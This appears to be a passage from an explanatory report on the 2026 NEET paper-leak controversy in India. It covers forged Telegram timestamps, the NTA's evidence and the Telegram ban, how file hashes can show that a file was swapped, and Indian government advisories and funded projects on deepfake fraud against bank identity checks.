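These outlets relayed the claim without describing any tests of their own. The demonstration is decent evidence that a file can change while keeping its old timestamp, but it can't show how anyone made a particular "leak" video.

The NTA had a better argument for that. Its director general, Abhishek Singh, described a video that seemed to show a NEET paper in a Telegram chat dated 1 May, two days before the examination. According to OrissaPost, the paper carried a unique identifier, which the NTA traced to a candidate in Anantnag, in Jammu and Kashmir. Camera footage and the attendance sheet confirmed that the candidate had received that copy on 3 May. This argument doesn't depend on how Telegram works, but it comes entirely from an agency with an interest in the result.

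Two details of the technical claim remain doubtful. The NTA's post gave a limit of 48 hours for such edits, but Singh's own example in Prokerala's *June 21 NEET re-test* (2026) is a message edited on the 4th to look as if it had been sent on the 1st, about three days earlier.

The other question is whether the change is really invisible. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said that the company had made its "edited" label more prominent, according to The Record, while Eastern Mirror (2026) reported him as saying that it was still working on this. Either way, a label already existed. It may not have appeared in Kamakoti's demonstration, or viewers may have overlooked it, and a forger can crop it out of a screenshot. Telegram's developer documentation also lists an edit date among the data stored with a message, so an investigator who has the message itself has more evidence than one who has only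 a screenshot.

Kamakoti and Singh both used the word "vulnerability", which is a little misleading because Telegram deliberately lets users edit messages. The mistake is to treat the time a message was sent as proof that it contained the same text then.

Another NDTV article (2026) credits Kamakoti with a warning about channels that charged ₹14,000 to ₹25,000, and sometimes ₹10 lakh (one million rupees), for papers they did not have. Prokerala's article attributes the same figures to Singh, in a separate video. NDTV probably mixed up the videos, so the prices shouldn't be quoted as Kamakoti's.

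Most of the criticism concerned the ban. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, called it a "disproportionate" response to examination fraud. Durov said the ban punished 150 million ordinary users and that the leaks had just moved to other apps. The NTA replied that it had tried narrower measures and new groups kept appearing, according to The Week (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi HC Dismisses Telegram's Plea Over NEET Retest Ban* (2026) reported on 19 June that the Delhi High Court had dismissed Telegram's challenge and upheld both the block and the curb on editing.

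*NEET Re-Test Row* (Rana, 2026) describes a technical challenge to Manindra Agrawal, the director of IIT Kanpur, rather than to Kamakoti. Two whistleblowers known from a controversy over school examinations disputed what Agrawal had said about misinformation and message editing.

In July Kamakoti said that the NEET paper had leaked through the people hired to set the questions. In NDTV's *'Human Integrity, Not Tech, Is Main Issue'*, he called the question setter the "root of trust" for any examination, and Business Today's *'It happened before the paper left NTA'* (2026) repeated the point on 1 August. This is compatible with his June warning about fake evidence of leaks, because insiders leaked a real paper and other people forged proof of leaks. But a candidate who took the June warning as reassurance about the cancelled examination would have been wrong.

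### What a file fingerprint could prove

The reports of the demonstration do not mention AI, and the forgery can be done without it. As with deepfakes, however, a viewer cannot establish where the material came from by looking at it. Unlike a deepfake, which shows a false scene, the Telegram forgery may use a genuine examination paper and falsify only the date. An expert who searched the PDF for signs of AI would find nothing and might wrongly take that as evidence that the leak was real.

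A record made in advance can help with both. A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that a program computes from every byte of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns "hello" into a code starting with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one starting with 185f8db3. Its designers intended to make it impossible for anyone to find two different files with the same code.

Suppose a teacher receives a PDF at 3:39 PM on Monday, computes its fingerprint, which starts with 7c1e, and gives the full code to a newspaper that prints it on Tuesday. On Wednesday the same message, still marked 3:39 PM, contains a PDF whose fingerprint starts with b09d. The mismatch shows that the file was replaced. The teacher needs a record that nobody can quietly change, such as the newspaper, because a fingerprint posted on Telegram would be as easy to edit as the file.

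The mismatch would not prove who replaced the file, when they wrote the new one, or whether either PDF is a real examination paper. The text might not even have changed, since resaving a document can alter a few bytes and so change its fingerprint. The comparison also requires that someone recorded a fingerprint on Monday.

The same method could help an honest whistleblower who obtained a real paper on 1 May. They could publish its fingerprint that day without revealing any questions, then release the file after the examination so that anyone could check that it matched. This would be far better evidence of a leak than a screenshot, and an editing trick could not produce it.

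### Deepfakes and India's response

Kamakoti does not mention deepfakes in the panel transcript, and the reports of his Telegram demonstration quote him only on edited messages. Five days before the NTA posted his video, IANS's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026) covered an Indian Home Ministry advisory about criminals who use deepfakes to pass identity checks.

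The fraud starts with a message, a phone call or a fake job interview. The criminal gets the victim on camera and persuades them to look at the screen, blink and turn their head. Liveness checks use these movements to distinguish a real person from a photograph. AI software then produces a moving copy of the victim's face, and sometimes their voice. The criminal may be able to use this copy to recover the victim's account or pass Video-KYC, the video call on which a bank verifies a new customer's identity.

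The ministry advised financial firms to build deepfake detection into customer sign-up. It told individuals to lock their biometric profiles, which it called the strongest defence, and to treat a sudden loss of mobile service as a possible sign that someone had taken over their number. Locking works even against a perfect fake, because the system then refuses the face altogether. The ministry said its advisory was not meant to imply a weakness in any particular service.

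Detection is harder to rely on, partly because most callers are genuine. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 verification calls are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fake calls but wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. It would flag 95 fake calls and 1,998 genuine ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct. A bank could still use the detector to decide which callers need a second check, but not to reject callers automatically.

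India is funding work on such detectors. On 30 July 2026 the government told parliament that it had approved 13 projects, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). One is Saakshya, a detection system that uses several AI agents, from IIT Jodhpur and Kamakoti's institute, IIT Madras, though the article does not link him to the project. AI Vishleshak is meant to improve the detection of forged audio and video, and IIT Kharagpur is working on detecting cloned voices in real time. The article gives no error rates for any of them, which a bank would need for the calculation above.

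The government had also amended its internet rules in February to require platforms to label permitted AI-generated content clearly and attach traceable metadata. This helps when people follow the rules, but a criminal impersonating a bank customer will not add the label. The requirement would not have helped with the Telegram forgery either, because an ordinary PDF swapped by hand contains nothing for the platform to label.
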